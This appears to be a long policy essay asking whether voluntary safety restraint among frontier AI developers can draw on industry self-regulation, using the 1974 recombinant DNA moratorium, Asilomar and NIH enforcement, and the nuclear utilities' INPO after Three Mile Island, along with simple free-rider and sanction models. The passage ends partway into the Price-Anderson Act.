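# Industry self-regulation as a precedent for restraint by AI companies: nuclear power, chemicals and recombinant DNA

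## Why competing firms would police one another

In industry self-regulation, an industry or profession sets and enforces rules for its own members, with or without a government regulator as well. A stock exchange, for example, may investigate its own brokers for fraud. Three cases of self-regulation for safety bear on what the builders of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could ask of one another. In 1974 biologists suspended some of their own experiments with recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms. In 1979, after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. In the 1980s chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a code of environmental, health and safety practice.

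Every firm that follows a safety rule spends money on it, but part of the benefit goes to rivals that may have spent nothing. Nash (2002), in *Industry Codes of Practice*, found that only about seven of the thousands of national trade associations in the United States had written a code of environmental management for their members. The chemical, oil and forestry industries, which had such codes, sold mostly to other manufacturers and had a bad reputation with the public. Drug makers had no such code and no plan for one, although a 1998 study that Nash cites estimated that the side effects of medicines killed more than 100,000 people a year in the United States. Nash reasons that people who take a medicine and get better have felt the benefit themselves, whereas few people knowingly buy anything from a maker of industrial chemicals.

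Those industries worried about their shared reputations, because the public judged each industry by its worst member. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled its oil in 1989, an executive at Amoco, a competitor, complained that his company now had to live with Exxon's sins. Economists have measured such damage, mostly through share prices, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects the results. A recall by one drug company took 1 percent off the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company with the faulty cars. Makers of over-the-counter medicines lost $4.06 billion after someone fatally tampered with packets of the painkiller Tylenol, and shares in electric utilities fell after Three Mile Island. Barnett and King concede that none of these studies isolates the reason. Investors may have expected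 lost customers, new regulation or a boycott, but the reason makes little difference to a competitor's shareholders.

Firms that share a reputation are tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from the good name or safety that others maintain without doing their share of the work. A refinery that skips its emergency drills still benefits when its neighbours' drills reassure the public. A voluntary scheme also invites adverse selection, the tendency of worse performers to join for the cover it gives them. A plant with frequent leaks, for example, might be especially keen to display the scheme's logo. To stop either, an industry needs a sanction, meaning any penalty for members that break the rules, such as a higher insurance premium after a bad inspection or a reprimand in front of other chief executives. Some schemes also have a government backstop, a public authority able and willing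 to act if the industry's own enforcement fails, such as a regulator with the power to revoke a plant's licence.

### A small model

Simple arithmetic shows how large the sanction has to be. The numbers here are invented for illustration and can be read as millions of dollars a year.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm c and lowers its probability of an accident by d. An accident costs the firm itself L, and it costs each of the other N − 1 firms in the industry S. A firm that thinks only of itself takes the precaution if

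dL > c

while the industry as a whole gains if

d(L + (N − 1)S) > c.

Suppose a precaution costs a firm 10 (c) and lowers its chance of an accident by one percentage point (d). An accident costs the firm that has it 500 (L) and each of the other firms 300 (S), and there are ten firms (N). The firm's own gain from the precaution is 1% of 500, or 5, which is less than the 10 it spends. The gain to all ten firms is 1% of 3,200, or 32, more than three times the cost. If all ten take the precaution, each ends up 22 better off than if none did, because it spends 10, gains 5 from its own lower risk and gains 27 from the lower risk at its nine rivals. But a firm that skips the precaution while the other nine take it still gains the 27 and spends nothing, so it ends up 5 better off than if it had joined them. Every firm has this same incentive to skip.

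If the industry catches a cheating firm with probability q and imposes a sanction s on it, the expected penalty for cheating is qs. The gap closes once qs is at least 5. A penalty of 10 is enough if the chance of detection is one in two, and a penalty of 50 is enough if the chance is one in ten.

A firm will take the precaution without pressure from others if an accident would cost it more than 1,000. King and Lenox (2000) make this point about DuPont in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. DuPont carried so much of the chemical industry's reputation that it could benefit from joining a common scheme even if other firms were free riders. If S were only 50, the ten firms together would gain 9.5 from a precaution that costs 10, so they would have no reason to organise. Barnett and King argue that a major disaster raises S because the public and the press then notice mishaps they would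 once have ignored. That would explain why safety schemes so often follow accidents.

So far nobody has lost a customer. A precaution that slows a firm down, or keeps its product off the market, adds a further cost r, the business that goes to rivals that do not hold back. A firm then complies only if

qs ≥ c + r − dL.

With r = 40, qs must reach 45, nine times the earlier figure. If the detection rate is one in ten, the penalty must be 450, nearly as much as the accident would cost the firm.

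For the group, r matters only if the business goes to a firm outside it. When the rule binds every rival, the 40 that one firm loses goes to another of the ten, so the group still gains 32 at a cost of 10. If all ten comply, no business moves, but each is still tempted to cheat because a firm that cheats alone can take 40 from the rest. If an eleventh firm stays outside the scheme and takes the 40, the ten spend 10 and lose 40 for a gain of 32, so they would do better without the rule.

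| Situation | Balance for the firm, without a sanction | Balance for the ten firms | Expected sanction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No business lost | 5 − 10 = −5 | 32 − 10 = +22 | 5 |
| r = 40, rule binds every rival | 5 − 10 − 40 = −45 | 32 − 10 = +22 | 45 |
| r = 40, all of it goes to outsiders | 5 − 10 − 40 = −45 | 32 − 10 − 40 = −18 | 45, but the ten have no reason to impose it |

On these numbers the scheme stops paying once more than 22 of the 40 leaks to outsiders.

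Researchers who model competition between AI developers include something like r from the start. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) describes a repeated game in which two developers choose, each round, between a safe and an unsafe course. They divide a fixed market in proportion to their speed, and the safe developer moves more slowly and pays for its precautions. If the market is worth 240 and an unsafe developer is twice as fast as a safe one, then, before costs, two safe developers would take 120 each, but a safe developer facing an unsafe one would take only 80. The difference is 40, the same as r above.

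An industry association will struggle to impose penalties on that scale. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often restricts the explicit penalties competitors can impose on each other. A member under pressure can also quit, which Nash considers a constant worry for associations that depend on dues, so no sanction can exceed what membership is worth to the firm. INPO's membership is worth a good deal because the utilities' mutual insurer sells policies only to members. Sanctions also require someone to carry them out. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) extends the same two-developer game with promises to play safe and penalties for breaking them. One strategy is to sign, keep the promise, and leave the costly work of punishing cheats to others; economists call such a player a second-order free rider. Another is never to sign,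 which in this model means never facing a penalty. A separate body that inspects and punishes on everyone's behalf deals with members who leave the punishing to others, but not with firms that never sign. In the ten-firm example with no outsiders, each firm could spend up to 22 on such a body before it cost more than it saved.

### Peer pressure or penalties

Scholars disagree about whether the sanction has to be a formal penalty, and King and Lenox describe both positions. Many economists, following Mancur Olson's 1960s work on collective action, hold that a scheme without explicit penalties will fail. They expect poor performers to join to hide among better ones, and other members to adopt the code on paper but skip the expensive parts because nobody checks. The scheme may even do harm by acting as a smoke screen, in King and Lenox's comparison. It makes companies look alike from outside,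 and a member that has an accident can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice.

Sociologists of institutions are more hopeful. Chief executives feel embarrassed when their companies do badly in front of their peers, and they want the embarrassment to end. Managers who work under a code for years may come to believe in it. Meetings between companies also spread techniques that save money as well as cutting pollution. In the model, embarrassment acts as a sanction that raises no antitrust objections, managers whose values change count some of their rivals' losses as their own, and shared know-how lowers c.

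Those who expect firms to police one another can point to real cases. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented fisheries, forests and aquifers whose users kept one another from overusing them without a state authority in charge, although standard theory predicted they would ruin them. But in Barnett and King's summary, these users succeeded when they could negotiate common rules, observe one another and enforce what they had agreed. Those conditions are hard for an industry to meet. Fishermen can see a neighbour's boat go out, but a firm cannot see how a competitor maintains its valves. If the probability of detection, q, is close to zero, it makes little difference whether the sanction, s, is a fine or shame, because executives cannot embarrass a colleague whose record they do not know.

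Self-regulation can survive some free riding. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which uses ten years of data on chemical firms, found evidence that firms took part to keep a generally useful institution going, rather than for a benefit that only participants received. But a scheme can survive this way without making anyone safer, so survival is weak evidence of success. King and Lenox tested the competing views by comparing how fast members and non-members improved. Members should improve faster if peer pressure works, and more slowly if opportunists fill the scheme.

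Self-regulation among AI companies is currently relatively informal. *Beyond Training* (2026) says it rests on reputation, contract and pressure between pairs of companies, and gives as examples the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the voluntary commitments made to the White House in 2023. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thinks that AI developers share a reputation much as nuclear utilities do, and that one careless developer could set back all of them (*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, 2025). He acknowledges that he had no accident from which to measure this effect.

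Trout also gives a reason for mutual policing that applies even if no developer is selfish. Suppose ten developers all want only to do good, and each has to judge whether a powerful new system is safe to release. If any one of them releases a dangerous system by mistake, the harm follows whatever the other nine decide. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 40 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers who share information before they act may catch one another's errors.

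### Lax by choice, strict under threat

An industry body with inspectors and real penalties still has to decide how hard to use them. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, studied this choice for financial markets, where the US government leaves some enforcement to bodies such as the New York Stock Exchange. In their model, a customer gives money to an agent to invest, and only the agent sees how the investment turned out. An agent who did well can report a poor result and keep the difference. The customer can deter this by promising the agent a large share of any good result, or by relying on someone to investigate poor reports. More investigation reduces the share that agents can command, so a body that serves its members' interests investigates less often than customers would want. In an earlier version of the paper (2000), such a body also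 sets lower penalties, and might even investigate less if investigations became cheaper.

*Self-regulation and Meta-regulation* (Van Koten, 2018) shows how the threat of government investigation can lead an industry body to police its own members. The government wants a certain total amount of investigation and will top up whatever the body leaves undone. But government investigations cost more, and customers pay for them, which drives some customers away. The body therefore does better to carry out just enough investigations itself that the government has no reason to step in. In equilibrium the government investigates nobody, but the threat still leaves customers better off. Van Koten and Andreas Ortmann found support for these predictions in laboratory experiments, reported in *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (2016).

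All this assumes that the government can see how strict the body really is. Van Koten changed that assumption, so that the body could announce one level of checking and carry out another. The good result then disappeared, because the body did no investigating and left everything to the government. His experiments again agreed with the theory. His remedy requires only that someone with authority over the body verify that it does what it announced and penalise it if it does not.

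These models cover fraud against paying customers, but accidents can also hurt people who never bought anything, which if anything makes the problem worse. The ten firms in the earlier example counted only their own losses. If each accident also did 5,000 of harm to the public, a stricter precaution that cost 60 and again lowered the risk by 1% would be worth 82 to the industry and the public together, but only 32 to the industry. An industry body that served its members perfectly would therefore reject it unless a credible outside threat gave them a reason to want it.

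### Rules on how and rules on whether

Restraint can mean doing an activity more carefully or not doing it for a time. Trout, borrowing from the economics of accident law, separates the care level, such as how cautiously someone drives each mile, from the activity level, such as how many miles he drives. INPO and Responsible Care set rules on how members run their plants, while the DNA moratorium governed whether scientists did certain experiments at all. For an AI company, testing a model before release is a matter of care, and agreeing not to build it yet is a matter of activity.

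Rules on how firms carry out an activity strain a scheme differently from rules on whether they may do it at all. A rule on how mostly costs c, since a utility that trains its operators better does not lose customers to a competitor by doing so. A rule on whether can make r very large, because any rival that carries on has the market to itself. Even if every firm stops and no customer moves, each loses that period's profit, which belongs in c. If this raises c from 10 to 40, the gain of 32 no longer covers it, unless the halt also cuts the risk by more than the ordinary precaution did. However, rules on whether are often easier to check. Trout observes that insurers usually find a client's care harder to assess than its amount of activity. That advantage shrinks if firms can carry on in secret.

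The same questions therefore apply to the biologists, the utilities, the chemical makers and the AI companies. Who had to join, and how much business could those who stayed out take from members? Did anyone inspect members' conduct, or only their paperwork? What did a member stand to lose from a breach, given the chance of getting caught and the option of leaving? Who oversaw the body, and were they able to see whether it did its job and willing to act if it did not?

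## Scientists suspend recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 to 1983

To make recombinant DNA, biologists cut DNA from different organisms with restriction enzymes. These proteins cut at particular points and often leave ends that stick to other DNA cut the same way. Biologists typically join a foreign gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy, and put the plasmid into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*). As the bacteria multiply, so do the copies of the foreign gene. By the summer of 1974, researchers had moved DNA from frogs and fruit flies into bacteria this way.

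*E. coli* lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. If a laboratory strain with a gene from a tumour virus escaped, it might settle in people's guts and pass the gene on. Biologists also worried about drug-resistant microbes, new plant diseases and gut bacteria that could digest cellulose, but nobody knew how likely any of these dangers was.

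Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, put one of his own experiments on hold before anyone asked the whole field to stop. He planned to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and to put the result into *E. coli*. In June 1971 his student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. SV40 was already distrusted because it had contaminated some lots of polio vaccine, as Fredrickson (1991) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. Berg was annoyed and incredulous, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI. But he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment. That summer he also lectured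 on his work at a school in Sicily. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* quotes a recollection that about eighty people there discussed the hazards over beer until midnight.

### The letters of 1973 and 1974

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), told a conference in New Hampshire about a method he had developed with Stanley Cohen of Stanford, which made it much easier to join DNA from any two organisms. Most of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences, and the meeting's two chairs wrote the letter. They warned that some of the new molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public (Singer and Soll, 1973). They asked for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines", but did not ask anyone to stop work.

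The academy put Berg in charge of the committee. By then other scientists were asking for plasmids, and some wanted them for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that he had given up. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*. His committee met in April 1974 and published its own letter on 26 July. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

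- Type 1: building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those strains did not already have. This type also covered plasmids that combined resistances to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
- Type 2: linking all or part of the DNA of a cancer-causing virus, or of any other animal virus, to a plasmid or other DNA that copies itself.

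The halt did not cover experiments that joined fragments of animal DNA to plasmids or to the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The committee urged researchers to weigh plans for such experiments carefully, because the DNA of many animal cells contains sequences also found in tumour viruses.

The deferral was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to contain them. Berg's committee asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory group that would oversee tests of the hazards, work out containment procedures and write guidelines. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975. The eleven signatories, who included Boyer and Cohen, admitted that the risk was only potential, that they had little data on it, and that the deferral might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

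Grace found that the committee limited the list of deferred experiments partly to improve the chance that other scientists would accept it.

### Asilomar and containment

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg's organising committee invited about 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The invitees included 16 reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

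The participants agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed room or a filtered air supply, or biological, using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected biological barriers to contribute most to containment. Proving that a strain was weaker would justify using a less elaborate room.

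| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess accurately and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that should not cause more disease, resist treatment or behave differently in nature | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that produces spray |
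| Moderate | Organisms with a real chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the room than outside, weakened bacteria and plasmids |
| High | Organisms that could do severe harm | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weakened strains |

Experiments combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature needed only the minimal level of containment. DNA from frogs or flies usually needed the low level and the safest available host. Random fragments of DNA from mammals or birds needed the moderate level and a weakened host, because they were more likely to contain a virus that could infect people. Researchers were still forbidden, for the time being, to clone DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, clone genes for toxins, or grow more than 10 litres of recombinant bacteria that could make harmful products.

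Berg and colleagues called the assignments interim and expected to revise them as knowledge improved. Rules for doing the work and a short list of bans replaced the halt.

The agreement came late and under some pressure. Grace writes that on the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, spoke about what scientists and their universities might owe if the research injured someone. The talk frightened many in the audience and encouraged them to produce recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they expected no consensus, but the participants insisted on one and backed the statement overwhelmingly. Cohen and James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, voted against it, although both had signed the 1974 letter.

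On the day the conference ended, NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. NIH announced full guidelines in June 1976.

### Why nobody broke the halt

The halt lasted seven months, and no breach of it has come to light. Cook-Deegan, who wrote the history *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for a US bioethics commission, knew of none. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* also describes universal compliance, despite protests from many scientists. At least one company stopped too. Johnson, a research executive at the drug maker Eli Lilly, wrote in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that the company halted its work until after Asilomar.

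Nobody inspected laboratories during those months, so a secret experiment could have escaped notice. But academic biologists earned credit by publishing, so a secret experiment was of little use to them, and a paper on a deferred experiment would have revealed the breach. The journals most likely to want such a paper had also sided with the committee. *Science*, *Nature* and the academy's *Proceedings* had all printed its letter, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. In the ten-firm model's terms, the probability of detection was close to one for any breach worth committing.

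The pause was also easier to arrange because few laboratories had the technique. Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that voluntary agreement was easier in such a small field than it would be in a modern one. Several of the people best able to do the experiments had signed the letter, and some of their rivals still depended on them for plasmids. This advantage was already fading, because Boyer's method was simple enough that almost anyone would soon be able to use it. Leading scientists became more worried as less skilled colleagues took it up.

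Scientists also sacrificed little by obeying the halt. It allowed most kinds of experiment to continue, and biologists could work on something else until the conference. They lost little priority because the halt lasted only seven months and their rivals stopped too. No one lost sales, since the technique had no practical application yet. A halt of several years might have been harder to sustain, because each laboratory would have had more reason to suspect the others of trying to get ahead.

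The funders' role is harder to judge. Grace points out that nobody enforced the halt, which weakens any claim that scientists complied to protect their grants. But NIH awarded grants on the advice of other scientists, so a biologist who defied the most eminent people in the field would soon have needed their good opinion. This pressure could work without formal enforcement, and it would be difficult to tell whether scientists complied because of it or out of conscience.

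### Grants, a city council and Congress

From 1976 NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants. It also required every institution that did recombinant DNA research to set up a committee to oversee the work. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA for Love of Money* (1976) reported that Harvard Medical School, which drew more than half its budget from federal grants, accepted the requirement quietly, although it was ready to fight Congress over a law that tied federal aid to its admissions policy. The guidelines also covered work that NIH had not funded if the institution received NIH support, so a university with that support had to oversee its privately funded scientists too.

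NIH was a government agency, but it could withhold funding more easily than it could police anyone. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, thought the advisory committee made a new regulator unnecessary. To avoid charges of secrecy, he opened the committee's meetings to the public and published transcripts, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

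The people living near the laboratories had no say in any of this. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, campaigned for a complete ban. In the summer of 1976 the city council halted all recombinant DNA research for three months, and it later extended the halt by four, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. The council also appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. In January 1977 it concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February the council, with Vellucci voting in favour, made almost all of the board's recommendations law.

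Cambridge had shown that a public authority could stop the work regardless of what the biologists had agreed among themselves. Several other towns passed similar measures, and opponents sought court injunctions. In March 1977 protesters interrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences by singing "We shall not be cloned". Members of Congress had already introduced two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. Cook-Deegan writes that people at the time thought a law was inevitable and argued only about its contents. Scientists lobbied against the stricter bills, but Harvard wanted federal control, largely because national standards would have freed it from its quarrel with the city.

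Congress passed none of the bills. The scientists' self-restraint had given legislators one reason not to act, since NIH already had guidelines and a committee to apply them. Berg told Grace that interest in a ban also faded once the research promised commercial products. If he is right, commercial prospects did as much to prevent a law as the scientists' restraint did.

Private companies that took no NIH money were the gap in this arrangement, because they had no grants to lose. Grace concludes that companies nevertheless seem always to have followed the guidelines, and more rigorously than most universities did. They had more money for safety and more to fear than a colleague's disapproval. An accident could have brought lawsuits or revived the bills in Congress, and companies would need approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell drugs made by bacteria. Johnson's company began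 work on human insulin before any federal guidelines for large-scale production existed, and then had to persuade others to accept production on that scale.

### Three cases and their penalties

The first known breach of the guidelines came out of a race in early 1977 between groups at UCSF and Harvard to clone the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making the human hormone in bacteria. Axel Ullrich, a postdoctoral researcher at UCSF, used a new plasmid called pBR322. NIH's advisory committee had approved it provisionally in January, but the rules also required the director to certify it. Ullrich had heard about the committee's decision third-hand, by telephone, and apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification. A colleague, Peter Seeburg, made the same mistake with the gene for growth hormone.

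UCSF destroyed the insulin clones on 19 March. Ullrich repeated the experiment with another plasmid, which NIH had certified on 18 April, and his laboratory chiefs announced their success at a press conference in May without mentioning the earlier attempt. Years before, Pollack had complained to his students about scientists who might do the messiest experiments in secret and then announce the result at a press conference.

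A reporter for *Science* exposed the story that September. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) repeated the scientists' claim that they had destroyed the bacteria as soon as they realised their error. But according to Cook-Deegan's dates, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that pBR322 was not certified, six weeks before the scientists destroyed the bacteria. They faced bad press and Senate hearings, but UCSF and NIH took no further action after investigating. A federal judge later questioned the findings of those investigations in a dispute over the university's insulin patent, which was still on appeal when Cook-Deegan wrote. The breach carried no real danger. NIH certified pBR322 in July, and it was safer than the second plasmid Ullrich used.

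Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School received a heavier penalty for a smaller lapse. He had sat on the committee that developed the guidelines, and he said openly that he thought the dangers imaginary. After the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request about his work, NIH found that it had no signed agreement covering his laboratory. The Harvard Crimson's *NIH Withholds DNA Research Funds* (1977) reported that NIH withheld his money for recombinant DNA research in December 1977, though he could still spend it on other work. NIH restored the money five months later, after both it and Harvard concluded that he had broken no safety rule.

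Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), knowingly broke the rules. In 1979 he asked a UCLA committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with sickle cell disease. A year later, while the committee was still undecided, he treated two women with thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The Israeli hospital's review committee had asked whether NIH's guidelines applied to his plan and had approved a version without recombinant genes. Cline used recombinant genes anyway, and argued afterwards that they improved the chance of success and added no risk. Meanwhile, the UCLA committee had rejected his original proposal because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

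The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980) reported that UCLA had asked Cline to step down temporarily as a division chief. He later resigned a leadership post. NIH withheld $162,283 in continued funding for one grant, attached conditions to his other grants, and required him to get its approval for any further experiments on people. For three years, anyone who reviewed his proposals in these fields received a report of the investigation. One member of the council that advised on the grant thought the penalty too harsh, but an appeals board of the federal health department upheld it in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). The case against him was mostly about the protection of patients, which was covered by separate federal regulations, and less about his breach of the DNA guidelines.

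Because NIH controlled grants, it could punish a scientist at an American university for what he did in a hospital overseas without a new law. But its penalties were inconsistent. UCSF's scientists lost no money after using an uncertified plasmid and keeping the results for weeks, while Thomas lost five months of funding over paperwork. NIH's monitoring hadn't uncovered either case. Its office for recombinant DNA described itself as desperately understaffed, so enforcement depended on a journalist and a campaign group.

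### The test in mice and the retreat from the rules

An NIH team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin also tested the central fear directly. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and can cause tumours in them. They joined the virus's complete DNA to a plasmid, put the plasmid into a weakened strain of *E. coli*, and gave the live bacteria to mice by feeding or injection. If the bacteria had delivered a working virus, the mice would have developed antibodies against it. The team reported in 1979 that mice given the bacteria showed no infection. The experiment tested only one virus in one kind of host, but it was close to the event that had worried Pollack in 1971, and its conditions favoured infection.

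NIH had begun to relax the guidelines before the paper appeared. In December 1977 an overflow crowd attended a public meeting on the changes, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Recombinant DNA* (1977), and the first major revision followed a year later. NIH amended the rules four more times by the end of 1980. Johnson attributes the loosening to practical experience and to advice from people who knew about infectious disease and containment, whereas most of the scientists at Asilomar had been molecular biologists. By 1983 human insulin made by recombinant bacteria was on sale.

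The feared organisms never appeared. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of Grace's findings, calls the dangers effectively nonexistent and notes that experts still disagree about whether the scientists of 1974 should have known better. The halt could still have been sensible, because it can be worth guarding against a danger that is unlikely. Laboratories also became safer in general, because the guidelines forced many untrained newcomers to the field to learn how to handle microbes.

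But it does mean that the precautions were never tested against the danger they were designed for. Grace considers a case in which the danger is real, organisms escape about once a month, and better containment halves the chance of an outbreak. The rules would then halve the problem if the organism caused a brief stomach ache, but would only delay the disaster by about a month if it could destroy civilisation. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers believed. And the scientists never had to decide whether to give up a large and promising part of their field for good, so their success with a short pause is poor evidence of how they would have decided.

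### Who set the agenda

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, complained that the organisers of Asilomar considered only the hazards of experiments that molecular biologists wanted to do. They deliberately excluded biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people, and said little about commercial uses. The historian Susan Wright made the related argument that scientists made themselves the obvious people to resolve the issue by treating it as a technical matter of containment. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of bioethics and politics, objects to the lesson others have drawn from Asilomar, that scientists should foresee the problems of a technology and that the public and its laws can follow.

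The way the meeting was run gives these criticisms some support. The organisers declined to publish one working group's dissent at length beside the main recommendations. Krimsky attributes this to a fear that visible disagreement would invite outsiders to take over. The organisers also edited the statement after the vote, which annoyed some who had voted for it. Cohen and Boyer later described an atmosphere so unpleasant that people were afraid to say what they thought. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the argument, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if his own work had been at stake.

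Berg conceded part of this. In a later account for *Nature*, paraphrased in Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, he observed that scientists at Asilomar saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. He also recalled a colleague's warning that if they did nothing, the public would turn against them and the government would step in. So the wish to head off legislation was present at the meeting, as the critics say. In his interview with Grace, Berg defended the meeting on other grounds, saying that the presence of reporters made it impossible to dismiss as a secret gathering and that the public trusted scientists more because they had raised the alarm themselves. He and David Baltimore, another organiser, thought that Asilomar succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, and that a similar process for stem cell research failed because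 that dispute was about values.

This explains well how 150 people reached agreement in a few days, but it is a weaker defence of leaving no one responsible for the excluded subjects. Weapons at least had their own treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). Human genetic engineering had no such treaty, and Cline's case forced NIH's advisory committee to take up gene therapy in the 1980s. When about 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 to consider the first meeting's legacy, the organisers put biological weapons on the programme, along with synthetic cells and the use of AI in biology.

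Later calls to halt research have depended less on a single funder. In January 2012 influenza researchers agreed to suspend experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. They planned to stop for 60 days but waited about a year, and American funders, who paid for much of the work, wrote new rules before their grantees resumed. The call to halt heritable genome editing, which Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* compares with the one in 1974, was less successful. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Several foreign colleagues had known of his plans, but none stopped him, and it was a Chinese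 court that punished him, with three years in prison. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror-image versions of life's ordinary molecules, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. The scientists urged funders not to support such work, but the technique was probably at least a decade away, so few laboratories had to give up an experiment they were ready to do.

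## Nuclear utilities build their own inspectorate, 1979 to 1989

American nuclear utilities organised after an accident, whereas the biologists of 1974 had paused over a danger that nobody had yet seen. The accident happened at Three Mile Island, on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. Early on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close, so cooling water drained out of the reactor. The operators misread their instruments, believed the reactor held too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, but the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area.

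Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the crew there had made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. Nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors, proposed fining the plant's owner $155,000, the legal maximum, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The NRC's historian called the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation in *Three Mile Island*.

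Other utilities suffered as well. The public's reaction kept the industry from expanding for more than thirty years, according to *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the national commission's report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The commission wanted oil companies to set up a similar inspectorate. Orders for new reactors had already fallen before 1979, so the accident was not the only cause. But every owner could see that another such accident might turn voters and regulators against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) after this predicament. Officials told him that before the accident each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself".

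President Carter appointed John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, to chair the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The commission found that the training of the plant's operators had met the NRC's standards, but that those standards were "shallow". It therefore recommended stricter regulation, but did not expect this to be enough. It said the industry must also "set and police its own standards of excellence", commission independent evaluations, and collect and share operating experience from every plant. It suggested that the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) might do this work. So the utilities had already decided to set up INPO when the commission reported in October 1979, and INPO began work in December.

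### A bill for someone else's accident

The law already tied the utilities together financially. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to make money available for accident victims and to encourage private companies to build reactors (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*). The Act capped what the industry would have to pay. Each owner now buys ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every owner in the country, regardless of whose reactor failed, pays a retrospective premium, charged after the accident, for each of its reactors.

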